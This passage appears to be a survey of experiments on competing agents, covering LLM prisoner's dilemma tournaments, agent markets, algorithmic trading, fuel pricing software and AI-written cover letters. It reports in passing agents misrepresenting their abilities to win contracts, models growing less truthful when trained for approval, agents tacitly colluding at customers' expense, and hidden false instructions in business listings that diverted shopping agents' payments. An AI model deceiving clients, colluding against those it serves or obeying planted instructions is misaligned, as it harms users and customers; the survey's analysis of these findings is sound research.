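An average counts every copy of a prompt separately. If a model wins on 60 of 100 prompts, adding 50 copies of a prompt it loses on cuts its win rate from 60% to 40%, although its abilities haven't changed. Copies of a model can distort ratings similarly, as in the earlier example with a second copy of strategy C.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 500 prompts and 17 models, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked first. They then added copies of prompts on which it did badly. With 250 copies, it fell well down the Elo ranking, but under their own method it stayed first even with 500 copies.

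The method treats evaluation as a game with three players. The king chooses a model to defend, the rebel chooses a model to challenge it, and the third player chooses a prompt. The king and the rebel each want their own model to give the better answer, and the rebel is penalized for choosing the same model as the king. The third player gets a higher payoff when the prompt clearly separates the two models.

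The method finds an equilibrium of this game and rates each model by how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it. A copied prompt gives the third player no new option, so it shouldn't affect the result, but it can because the game has many equilibria and the usual way of choosing one starts by spreading the weight evenly across the options. With two different prompts, each starts with half the weight. Adding three copies of the second leaves the first with only a fifth. Liu and colleagues therefore designed a measure of variety that treats identical options as one, so the first prompt still starts with half.

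In the simulation, developers who aimed for this rating improved a wider range of skills, because the prompts that mattered changed whenever the leading models became too similar. Game Arena uses a version of the method for Werewolf, with roles instead of prompts, so that a model can't earn a high rating just by doing well in roles where most models succeed.

The method's ratings emphasise the prompts that separate the best models, which may not be the ones that most people need. The method also can't distinguish identical prompts sent to manipulate the ranking from those sent by thousands of people with the same problem. In the second case, an ordinary average would reflect demand better. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory. They also warn that Gemini 1.5 Pro may have favoured its own answers as a judge, so its first place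 is weak evidence that it was the best model.

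## Experiments with populations and markets of language-model agents

Some experiments let successful agents multiply or pass on their instructions, which the chess and poker contests did not. Others measure an advantage once, in a realistic market, without testing whether it would spread.

### A prisoner's dilemma in which winners multiply

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Across seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 decisions and gave a reason for each.

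Six tournaments began with 24 agents, two for each of 12 strategies. Ten strategies were simple programs, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. The other two were models from OpenAI and Google. The seventh tournament had 20 agents, most of them language models. In each of five phases, every agent played every other. After a phase, the number of agents using a strategy changed according to

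new number = old number × (strategy's score per move / average score)²

The researchers then rounded the results to whole agents and kept the total constant. This rule works like the replicator equation in discrete steps, except that squaring makes selection stronger.

The models were given the probability p that a match would end after any round. A match lasts nine or ten rounds on average when p is 10%, and only 1.3 when p is 75%. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates scores an average of about 3/p points per match, and a player who always defects averages 5 + (1 − p)/p. Always cooperating therefore scores higher only if p is below 50%.

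The table shows how many agents ran on each company's model in the first and last phases.

| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini | OpenAI | Most common at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Win-stay, lose-shift (6) |
| Older | 25% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | Tit for tat (3) |
| Newer | 10% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 | Bayesian program (7) |
| Newer | 25% | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 | All equal (2 each) |
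| Newer | 75% | 2 → 16 | 2 → 0 | Gemini (16) |
| Newer, with a random player added each phase | 10% | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 | Bayesian program and a forgiving tit for tat (4 each) |
| Mostly language models | 10% | 4 → 6 | 4 → 3 | Gemini and Bayesian program (6 each) |

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and otherwise switches. The Bayesian program estimates the opponent's strategy from its moves and plays the best reply. In the last tournament, the number of agents using Anthropic's Claude also rose from four to five.

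Gemini's advantage compounded most when matches were short. In the 75% tournament, it defected almost every time, and its numbers rose from 2 to 4, 8 and then 17 before settling at 16. OpenAI's model cooperated in 96% of its moves and disappeared after two phases. The only other survivor was a version of tit for tat that starts by defecting. The survivors almost always defect against each other, so they get about 1 point per move, whereas a population of cooperators would get 3. The donation game led to the same kind of equilibrium, but in this tournament a language model took over the population.

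Over the whole tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and OpenAI's model 2.17. This gap seems too small to explain the outcome, but it probably understates Gemini's advantage. OpenAI's model played only in the first two phases, when there were still many cooperators, while Gemini's average probably includes the later phases, when it mostly met other defectors.

The same Gemini model cooperated in 85% of its moves when p was 10%. The strategy that spread therefore depends on how long a match is likely to last, rather than being "always defect". If matches became longer again, a population of Gemini agents might go back to cooperating.

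Rounding partly explains why the two tournaments at 25% look so stable. A strategy with two agents gains a third only if the formula gives about 2.5, which requires a score 12% above average. A strategy that scored 5% above average would normally have stayed at two agents in every phase, whereas in a population of thousands it would have grown by about 10% per phase. These tournaments therefore can't show whether a small advantage spreads. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each of their main tournaments only once, with small models that newer generations have since replaced.

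### Cooperation across generations

In an earlier experiment, agents could learn from the previous generation's winners. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave each of 12 agents 10 units of a resource. In each round, one member of each pair could give units to the other, which received twice the amount given. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in its last donation, and how generous earlier partners in the chain had been. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again. The experiment ran for ten generations.

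The researchers ran the experiment five times with each of three models. Average wealth rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. But cooperation took hold in only three of the five Claude runs. In those runs, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

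Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a run succeeds only if initial generosity is above some threshold, as in the stag hunt. This is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence. Even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two runs that failed were also the two that started out least generous.

In another version of the experiment, agents could punish someone by spending units to take away twice as many from them. Claude agents did so in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than without this option. Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

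Selection may not have caused all of these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Such a bias in how new agents rewrite strategies could push a population towards or away from cooperation even if generous agents had no advantage.

Results with newer models are less encouraging. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games in which individual and group interests conflict. When simulated users copied whoever earned most, larger groups in all three games settled into equilibria with mostly selfish strategies and low payoffs. In groups of four, some cooperation survived in two of the games because groups with more cooperators did better.

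Group size matters partly because a contributor gets less back in a larger group. If every point put into a shared pot is doubled and the group divides the pot equally, a contributor gets back half of each point in a group of four, but only a fiftieth in a group of 100.

In this simulation, the advantage of selfishness did compound over hundreds of generations. But the simulation assumes that users can see how much others earn and care only about earnings. It leaves out brand loyalty and the effort of switching, which would slow the spread of selfishness and might sometimes stop it.

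Language models may also affect cooperation by judging who deserves help. Under the simplest norm, image scoring, anyone who refuses to help gets a worse reputation, even for refusing to help a free rider. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that most model families are moving towards a norm that doesn't penalize refusing a free rider, which supports more cooperation when reputations are public. Only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a norm that would produce the most cooperation possible, and nearly all the models judged donors partly by the gender and cultural background that their names suggested.

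### Selecting for one trait and changing another

A strategy can also spread because it saves money, and it can bring an unwanted trait with it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions. The agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

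In one market, agents were fined 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers had no penalty, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a piece of text) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a control condition without money, two agents chosen at random disappeared each round, and any survivor could pass on its instructions.

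| Condition | Correct answers, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round | Final agents descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 47% |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 32% |

The advantage compounded over the 25 rounds, most strongly in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of that market's ten runs, every final agent descended from a single founder. This market and the control replaced the same number of agents per round, about two, so replacement alone can't explain why one lineage became so dominant. The control also addresses the problem Vallinder and Hughes faced. Rewriting alone seemed to push agents towards longer and more accurate answers, though this change was not statistically significant, while selection for cheap answers pushed them the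 other way.

Accuracy collapsed because the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working. Nobody rewarded wrong answers, and the agents could not have planned the collapse, because the researchers never told them the payment rule or gave them any feedback.

The agents themselves lost less as a result. An average agent lost 209 units a round when answers used 309 tokens, and 60 units when they used 160. Customers were harmed, because the amount they paid per correct answer rose from 270 units at the start to 1,000 at the end. In a real market, customers who noticed the errors would probably stop paying. The same selection would be more dangerous for qualities that customers find hard to check, such as whether an agent has run its safety tests.

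Competition may make language-model agents less truthful. El and Zou (2025) trained models to win customers, votes or attention, and the models became less truthful as they got better at winning. Pilgrim and colleagues describe this as a rise in harmful behaviour among agents trained for an audience's approval. They also cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents rewrote their own instructions after bidding for contracts, and won more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. In both experiments the advantage came from adapting individual agents, so neither shows that dishonest agents would displace honest ones.

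### Whether falling behind makes players less safe

AI companies may skip safety precautions because a rival is ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this idea in a game with human players rather than AI agents. They recruited the players through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and 340 finished the experiment.

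Each person played one race against one rival. In every round, both chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The choices also earned points at once:

| Own choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

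Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the average under these rules. If both players always choose safe, each gets 9 points plus half the prize, for a total of 59. If both always choose unsafe, each gets 68 points unless they lose them all to a setback. Their expected score is then 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. It is therefore slightly better for both players to always choose unsafe than safe when the maximum risk is 10%, but much worse when it is 60% or 90%.

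The researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Players chose the unsafe option about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90% (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose the unsafe option more often than in the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

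The results about competition come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data. The clearest result is that players responded to each other. In the most detailed analysis, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if a rival had just chosen it.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safe in the previous round, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead, not behind, were slightly more likely to choose it again.

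Each pair played only once, so no strategy could spread from one race to the next. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added a model in which players copy more successful ones. It fits the data best when copying depends very little on success. With those settings, a player has a 52.5% chance of copying someone who earns 10 points more, compared with 50% for someone who earns the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people match a rival's risky choices than that selection favours risk-takers.

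### Stronger models and faster replies in markets

The market experiments are closer to real commerce but measure advantages only once. In Anthropic's market, described at the start, the same buyer and seller traded the same broken bike in two runs. The seller's agent got $38 for the bike when running on Haiku, the weaker model, and $65 when running on Opus.

Opus agents sold items to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18, and to other Opus agents for an average of $18.63. Much of this $5.55 gap probably comes from differences in the items sold, because Haiku buyers paid an estimated $2.45 more than Opus buyers for the same item. That estimate may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

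The advantage came from the model, not from the bargaining instructions people gave it. Participants who asked their agents to negotiate aggressively sold items for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Buyers who gave such instructions did not pay less either. Users in such a market would gain by copying each other's choice of model, but not each other's instructions.

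Advantages could not compound in this experiment because all four runs took place side by side, and participants could not use their profits to buy a better agent and didn't know which model they had. The haggling experiments by Zhu and colleagues, which gave similar results, also compared fixed models and did not let users switch.

Agents may find it easier to copy a competitor's speed than its skill. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, in which customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors and negotiate with the businesses' agents. The customers' agents strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer. Depending on the model and type of business, they accepted the first of three offers 60% to 100% of the time, and in most cases they almost never accepted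 the third.

Bansal and colleagues describe a 10-fold to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality when agents choose among offers, but the advantage was smaller in some cases. For example, when GPT-4.1 was looking for contractors, it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. Taking the first offer does no harm if the others are no better.

Other results suggest that agents' habit of accepting early offers can harm customers. Bansal and colleagues measured a customer's benefit as the value of an order that met all requirements, minus its price. When they showed the agents 100 search results instead of three, the benefit fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

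A preference for speed could lead to the same kind of race as in the first example, where businesses paid a fee for the stronger agent. Suppose three equally good businesses compete for orders worth $10 each in profit, and a faster system costs a business $1 per order, whether or not it wins the order. If one business buys the system and gets 60% of the orders, its expected profit per order rises from $3.33 to $5. The other two then have a reason to buy it. Once all three have it, each gets a third of the orders again, and its expected profit per order falls to $2.33 after paying for the system.

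Nobody has tested whether businesses would race to make the first offer, because the simulated businesses could not learn or invest. They would have no reason to race if customers' agents waited for several offers before choosing. One developer could make that change for millions of users at once, and those users would benefit even if no other developer did the same.

Dishonesty gave businesses an advantage only when customer agents ran on certain models. When a business hid false instructions in its description, agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models often sent it all their payments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick, including fake awards and invented reviews. A trick that works on older models could therefore spread among businesses and then stop working as customers upgrade.

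### When agents cooperate at someone else's expense

Agents sometimes compete less hard than the theory predicts. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Gemini Pro play two economic games. The agents reached the Nash equilibrium when told to maximise their profit only in the current round. When they played for total profit over several rounds, they could learn to cooperate and earn more.

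In one game, two agents each choose a quantity to sell, and each unit earns 15 minus the total quantity. At the Nash equilibrium, both choose 5 and earn 25. In the experiment, one agent cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed two rounds later, and by the fifth round both had settled at 3.75, where each earns 28.1.

Yao and colleagues call this the social optimum, but their measure of social welfare adds up only the agents' own payoffs. If the agents are two sellers without production costs, the price is 15 minus the total quantity. The effect on their customers then follows from standard economics:

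| | Nash equilibrium | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Total quantity | 10 | 7.5 |
| Price | 5 | 7.5 |
| Sellers' combined profit | 50 | 56.3 |
| Customers' gain from buying | 50 | 28.1 |
| Total | 100 | 84.4 |

The sellers gain 6.3 and the customers lose 21.9. The formula can also describe two buyers who hold down a supplier's price, in which case the supplier loses 21.9. Economists would call either arrangement collusion.

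The other game has the same problem. Two agents bid for shares of a network's capacity, and each gets a share proportional to its bid. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the capacity and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9. The network's owner then receives 0.2 instead of 1, so everything the agents gain comes from the owner.

The agents in this game were told that lower bids would benefit all of them, advised to signal with a low bid, and told to punish any agent that took advantage. The experiment therefore shows that agents can carry out a cooperative plan without communicating, but not that they would come up with one on their own.

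Cooperation could also break down. In the quantity game, an agent whose rival chooses 3.75 can earn 31.6 by raising its quantity to 5.6, which cuts the rival's profit to 21.1. When the researchers made one agent do this, the other raised its quantity in the next round and returned to 3.75 after the first backed down. Agents also became more selfish as the last round approached. With more than two agents, cooperation failed if they could see only the total, not each other's choices.

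These agents changed their behaviour over several rounds, but no agent replaced another, so the experiment can't show whether colluding agents would spread through a population. Users would have a reason to copy colluding agents, since they earn more than agents that compete. Measured only by owners' profits, a population of colluding agents would count as successful, even though customers lost more than the owners gained.

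### When it pays to be different

In some markets, the best agent becomes less valuable when others copy it. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies producers who use AI to create content and earn less when others create the same thing. The paper's example is Scattergories, a word game in which players name something in a category that begins with a given letter, and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. Two people who use the same chatbot are likely to give the same answer, in which case neither scores.

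A weaker chatbot can stay in use when players score nothing for repeating each other's answers. Suppose one chatbot gives a valid answer 90% of the time and another 70%. If two players use the same chatbot, half of their valid answers score nothing because the other player has given the same one. This never happens if they use different chatbots.

| Own chatbot | Opponent uses the better one | Opponent uses the weaker one |
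|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Weaker | 0.70 | 0.35 |

If everyone uses the better chatbot, a player gains by switching to the weaker one. Copying therefore leads to a stable mixture, as in the game of chicken, with about 69% of players using the better chatbot. The average score would be slightly higher if only 56% used it. This agrees with Raghavan's general results that competition increases variety but leaves less of it than would be best for the group.

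Raghavan also tested the idea by having language models play Scattergories. The best model depended on how strong the competition was, and the results suggest that worse models would keep some of the market. Raghavan calculated where a market would settle but did not observe users switching between models over time.

The effect occurs only when similarity is a disadvantage, as it often is in advertising, art and entertainment. It doesn't occur in bargaining over a used bike, where the stronger agent keeps its advantage no matter how many others use that agent.

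## Small advantages in deployed trading, pricing and hiring systems

Stock exchanges, petrol stations and online job platforms have used competing software for years. Their records cover far more deals than the experiments with language-model agents, and the participants' own income was at stake. But researchers did not choose who used which software, so it is harder to tell what effect the software had.

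### How being microseconds faster pays

Stock exchanges depend on market makers, firms that post standing offers to buy and to sell. They earn the spread, the gap between their two prices. Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares at $100.00 in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, which makes the fund's shares worth $100.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel the outdated offer, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains five cents a share at the market maker's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

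The first message wins everything, however small its lead. If ten firms, including the market maker, are equally fast, each comes first a tenth of the time. If one firm gets a microsecond (a millionth of a second) ahead of the others, it comes first almost every time, while one that falls a microsecond behind almost never does. Each firm therefore has to match its rivals' investments to keep its share of the wins. Firms have paid for microwave links between cities, undersea cables, specialised hardware and space on the roofs of exchanges. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) note in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that traders used to measure the race in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and now measure it in microseconds or even nanoseconds (billionths).

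This spending doesn't increase the profit available. An outdated offer is worth five cents a share whether the fastest order arrives in a millisecond or a microsecond. If all the firms buy the same faster link, each wins as often as before but also has to pay for the link, as with the fee in the market example. Investors pay too, because market makers widen the spread to make up for their losses on outdated offers.

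### What the races are worth

Ordinary exchange data leave out failed orders, so they show only who won a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, for 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

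| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 stock | 537, or about one a minute |
| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5–10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Share of races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Total value per year, UK shares | About £60 million |
| Total value per year, shares worldwide | About $5 billion |

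The gaps between messages are so short that in about 4% of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers let a slightly later message win. Even at the 90th percentile, a race was worth only about £7, and a fifth of races showed a loss one second later.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about 0.005% on other trading, or 53 pence on a trade of £10,000. The spread on such a trade was a little over £3, so removing the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. Their worldwide estimate is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks on one exchange. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must arrive to count as a race.

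Much of the money flows from other market participants to the fastest firms. In races, the top six firms took about 80% of the offers that were accepted but had posted only 42% of them.

The $5 billion is the total that firms compete for in the races, which may differ from the amount wasted. If firms spend all of it on speed, they gain nothing from the races, and investors in effect pay for the cables and hardware. If they spend less, the rest is profit, and the winners have a reason to defend the current system. In both cases investors do worse than they would in an electronic market without races. They may still do better than they did when people traded on exchange floors, since Aquilina and colleagues say the move to electronic trading lowered trading costs overall.

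### Trading in batches

No single firm can end the race by slowing down, but an exchange can make speed less valuable. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and matches them all at a single price. A lead of five microseconds matters only if it gets an order into an earlier batch than a rival's, which happens about one time in 20,000. Otherwise both orders are in the same batch, and the buyers have to outbid each other. In the example above, they would push the price up towards $100.05, so the market maker would lose little.

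The Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change in 2020, moving from batch auctions to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, found that market makers' losses to better-informed or faster traders rose substantially, as the theory predicts, though reductions in other trading costs offset part of the rise. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), which compares Taiwan with Hong Kong, is much more favourable to continuous trading, reporting lower spreads and more stable prices. Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in the outcome.

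Both studies found that trading volume rose. Citadel Securities counts this as a benefit, while Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage probably caused it. Since latency arbitrage races made up more than a fifth of trading in London's largest stocks, higher volume alone doesn't show that a market is healthier.

Other exchanges have kept continuous trading but added a speed bump, a short deliberate delay. In 2019 Eurex, a European derivatives exchange, introduced one that delays orders to take an offer but not messages to cancel one, which gives market makers a head start. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, found that French equity options became easier to trade there. *Adverse Selection, Speed Bumps and Asset Market Quality* found that longer delays on the betting exchange Betfair also narrowed spreads and increased volume.

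Results elsewhere are mixed. Zhu (2022) found that a speed bump improved trading on the American exchange IEX, while a similar one on NYSE American made little difference. A study of the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha, described in UNSW BusinessThink's *How speed bumps are curbing high frequency traders*, concluded that speed bumps may raise costs for large investors and make the market as a whole work less well. Traders can choose among several exchanges, so a delay on one may improve trading there by sending harmful orders to the others.

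The runaway selling of the 2010 flash crash gave no strategy a lasting lead. The race to trade fastest, by contrast, does a small amount of harm every minute, and the same few firms keep winning. A temporary trading halt can interrupt a crash, but the race resumes when trading does.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Faster software makes stock trading firms compete harder, but pricing software seems to have made German petrol stations compete less. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after such software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government office, which shares the data with apps for drivers. Pricing software can use the same data to track every rival's prices.

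Nobody published a list of the stations that bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They used four signs:

- how often a station changed its price each day
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes
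- how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil
- how strongly it responded to local weather

For each sign, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted the station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two signs fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in summer 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore used the share of adopters within a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt, because a brand's head office may subsidise the software for reasons unrelated to conditions at any one station. This method could still mislead if brands changed other parts of their pricing policy at the same time.

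Adoption raised margins (the difference between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15% on average. The effect depended on local competition. The first three rows below come from a 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues, which treated each postcode as a market. The last row comes from Clark and Ershov's summary of the final version.

| Stations in the local market | Adopters | Change in average margin |
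|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change |
| Two | One | No change |
| Two | Both | +38%, or 3.2 cents a litre |
| Two or three | All | Almost +40% |

The draft used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified 30% of stations as adopters, and estimated an average rise of 9%. The estimated average effect therefore depends on the method, but the pattern by number of competitors appeared in both versions.

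If the software only predicted demand better, a station without competitors should have gained too. The timing also suggests weaker competition, because margins in the draft began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. By then each station was more likely than before to cut its own price immediately when a rival did, but no more likely to follow an increase.

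Quick responses from rivals make price cuts unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents a litre. One morning, the first station lowers its margin to 9 cents and sells at a rate of 1,300 litres a day until the other matches the cut. Both then sell 1,000 litres a day at 9 cents until prices reset the next morning. The first station earns at a rate of €17 a day more than before while its price is lower, and €10 a day less once the rival matches it. The cut pays only if the rival takes longer than about nine hours to respond. If the rival's software responds after an hour, the first station loses almost €9.

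### Better for sellers, worse for buyers

The new equilibrium is better for the stations and worse for drivers. In the draft, prices in two-station markets rose by 4 cents a litre when both stations adopted, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. If drivers buy about as much fuel as before, most of what they lose goes to the stations. If drivers count as participants, the equilibrium is undesirable, because they greatly outnumber stations.

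The large gain in margins came only when both stations had the software. In markets with one adopter, the average margin stayed the same. The adopter may have gained at its neighbour's expense, which an average would hide, but the results don't fit a simple story in which one station gains an edge and its neighbour copies it. They are closer to the stag hunt than to the donation game. Stations may have adopted the software alone, without higher margins, because head offices supported them or because it saved work in setting prices.

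The researchers found no direct evidence of an illegal agreement, and software can raise prices in other ways. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows in a theoretical model that when one firm has better pricing technology, all firms may charge more without colluding. But margins did not change in German petrol markets with only one adopter, which counts against this explanation there. Alternatively, neighbouring stations may have bought the same program, which then coordinated their prices. The researchers can't tell, because the data don't include which program each station used.

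Since 1 April 2026, a German law has allowed fuel stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, but to lower them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) estimates that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant change for diesel. Stations can still match a rival's cut immediately, and the rule may discourage cuts because a station that lowers its price can't raise it again until the next noon. The law was a response to an energy crisis, which may also have affected margins, and the study covers only 28 days around the change, with the effect weakening after the first days.

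### AI-written job applications

An advantage can also disappear once many people have it. On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a cover letter. Letters tailored to the job used to be informative because they took effort to write. Suppose a tailored letter raises a worker's expected earnings by $4 and takes a good worker $2 worth of time but a poor worker $6 worth. Only good workers write one, so employers can use the letters to find them. If software cuts this time to nearly nothing, everyone sends a tailored letter, and employers learn little from it. Workers keep sending them because a generic letter would make them look worse than the rest.

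Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, compared applications for coding jobs on the platform before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, using data on about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications. A language model scored each letter from 0 to 18 on how well it was tailored to the job. The researchers then estimated how much an employer would pay for a better letter, given the worker's price, reputation and country.

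| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of one extra point | $9.20 | $3.30 |
| Value of a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |

The values per point, calculated from Galdin and Silbert's estimates, fell by 64%. They fell more than the values in the last row because scores also became more spread out. Letters had lost much, but not all, of their value to employers.

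Employers had good reason to give cover letters less weight. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application wrote better-tailored letters, and hired workers with better-tailored letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT's release, how well a letter was tailored no longer predicted the rating. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less well tailored.

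Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which cover letters carry no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because workers now competed mainly on price and able workers tended to need higher pay. Workers as a group lost 4% of their gains from the market, even though they no longer spent time on letters. Employers gained slightly. These figures come from a model, and letters kept some of their value in the real market.

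### A gain that lasted two months

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of that AI tool in April 2023. The tool wrote a tailored letter with one click, but only for workers on certain paid plans, and employers couldn't see who had used it. Using 5.5 million applications to about 107,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, they compared changes among workers who had access with changes among those who didn't. They measured tailoring by how many keywords a letter shared with the job description.

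Using the tool raised the tailoring of letters by 1.36 standard deviations, and the weakest writers gained most. Access to the tool increased a worker's chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by 0.43 percentage points from a base of 7%. For applications that used the tool, the estimated increase was 3.6 percentage points. Both increases were only weakly significant, and they faded after two months, although the letters stayed as well tailored as before. Employers may have learned to recognise these letters.

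Much of the initial gain may have come at the expense of applicants without the tool. Workers with access sent about 85% of applications. If the total number of callbacks had stayed fixed, a 0.43-point gap would mean a gain of 0.06 points for workers with access and a loss of 0.37 points for those without.

Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51% after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers by 79%. Employers relied slightly more on workers' past reviews when choosing whom to contact, which favours established workers over newcomers. The shares of jobs that led to a callback, a hire or a completed job didn't visibly change. Workers submitted more than three quarters of the AI letters within a minute of clicking the button, so this race, unlike the race for speed, saved them effort, and the harm came from employers losing information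 about applicants.

Two studies support parts of this account. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improve cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but do not lead to more interviews, because they mostly improve standard passages that matter little to recruiters. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) report in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* that after ChatGPT's release, clients on Upwork, another freelancing platform, gave less weight to workers' skills and experience and more to price in the fields most exposed to AI. One possible reason is that clients trust written profiles less, but AI may also have made some skills less valuable for the work itself.

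### Copying, better products and common shocks

Field data can show who won, what customers paid and whether an advantage lasted. To show that the advantage made a strategy spread, the data would also have to show that early users did better than their rivals and that others adopted the strategy for that reason.

The London records show which firms won and lost, but they cover only nine weeks, too short a period to show how the top six firms reached that position. Aquilina and colleagues cite Swedish evidence that faster trading firms earn more. Speed may have raised those firms' earnings, but firms that earn more can also afford faster systems, and large firms may have better staff and forecasts. Firms could have grown through profits, scale or better products, and each would produce the same concentrated market.

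The timing of adoption can help distinguish copying from a common shock. A strategy that spreads by copying starts slowly, whereas many firms may adopt a new product as soon as it goes on sale. The cluster of German stations in the summer of 2017 looks more like the second pattern, though the adoption dates are estimates.

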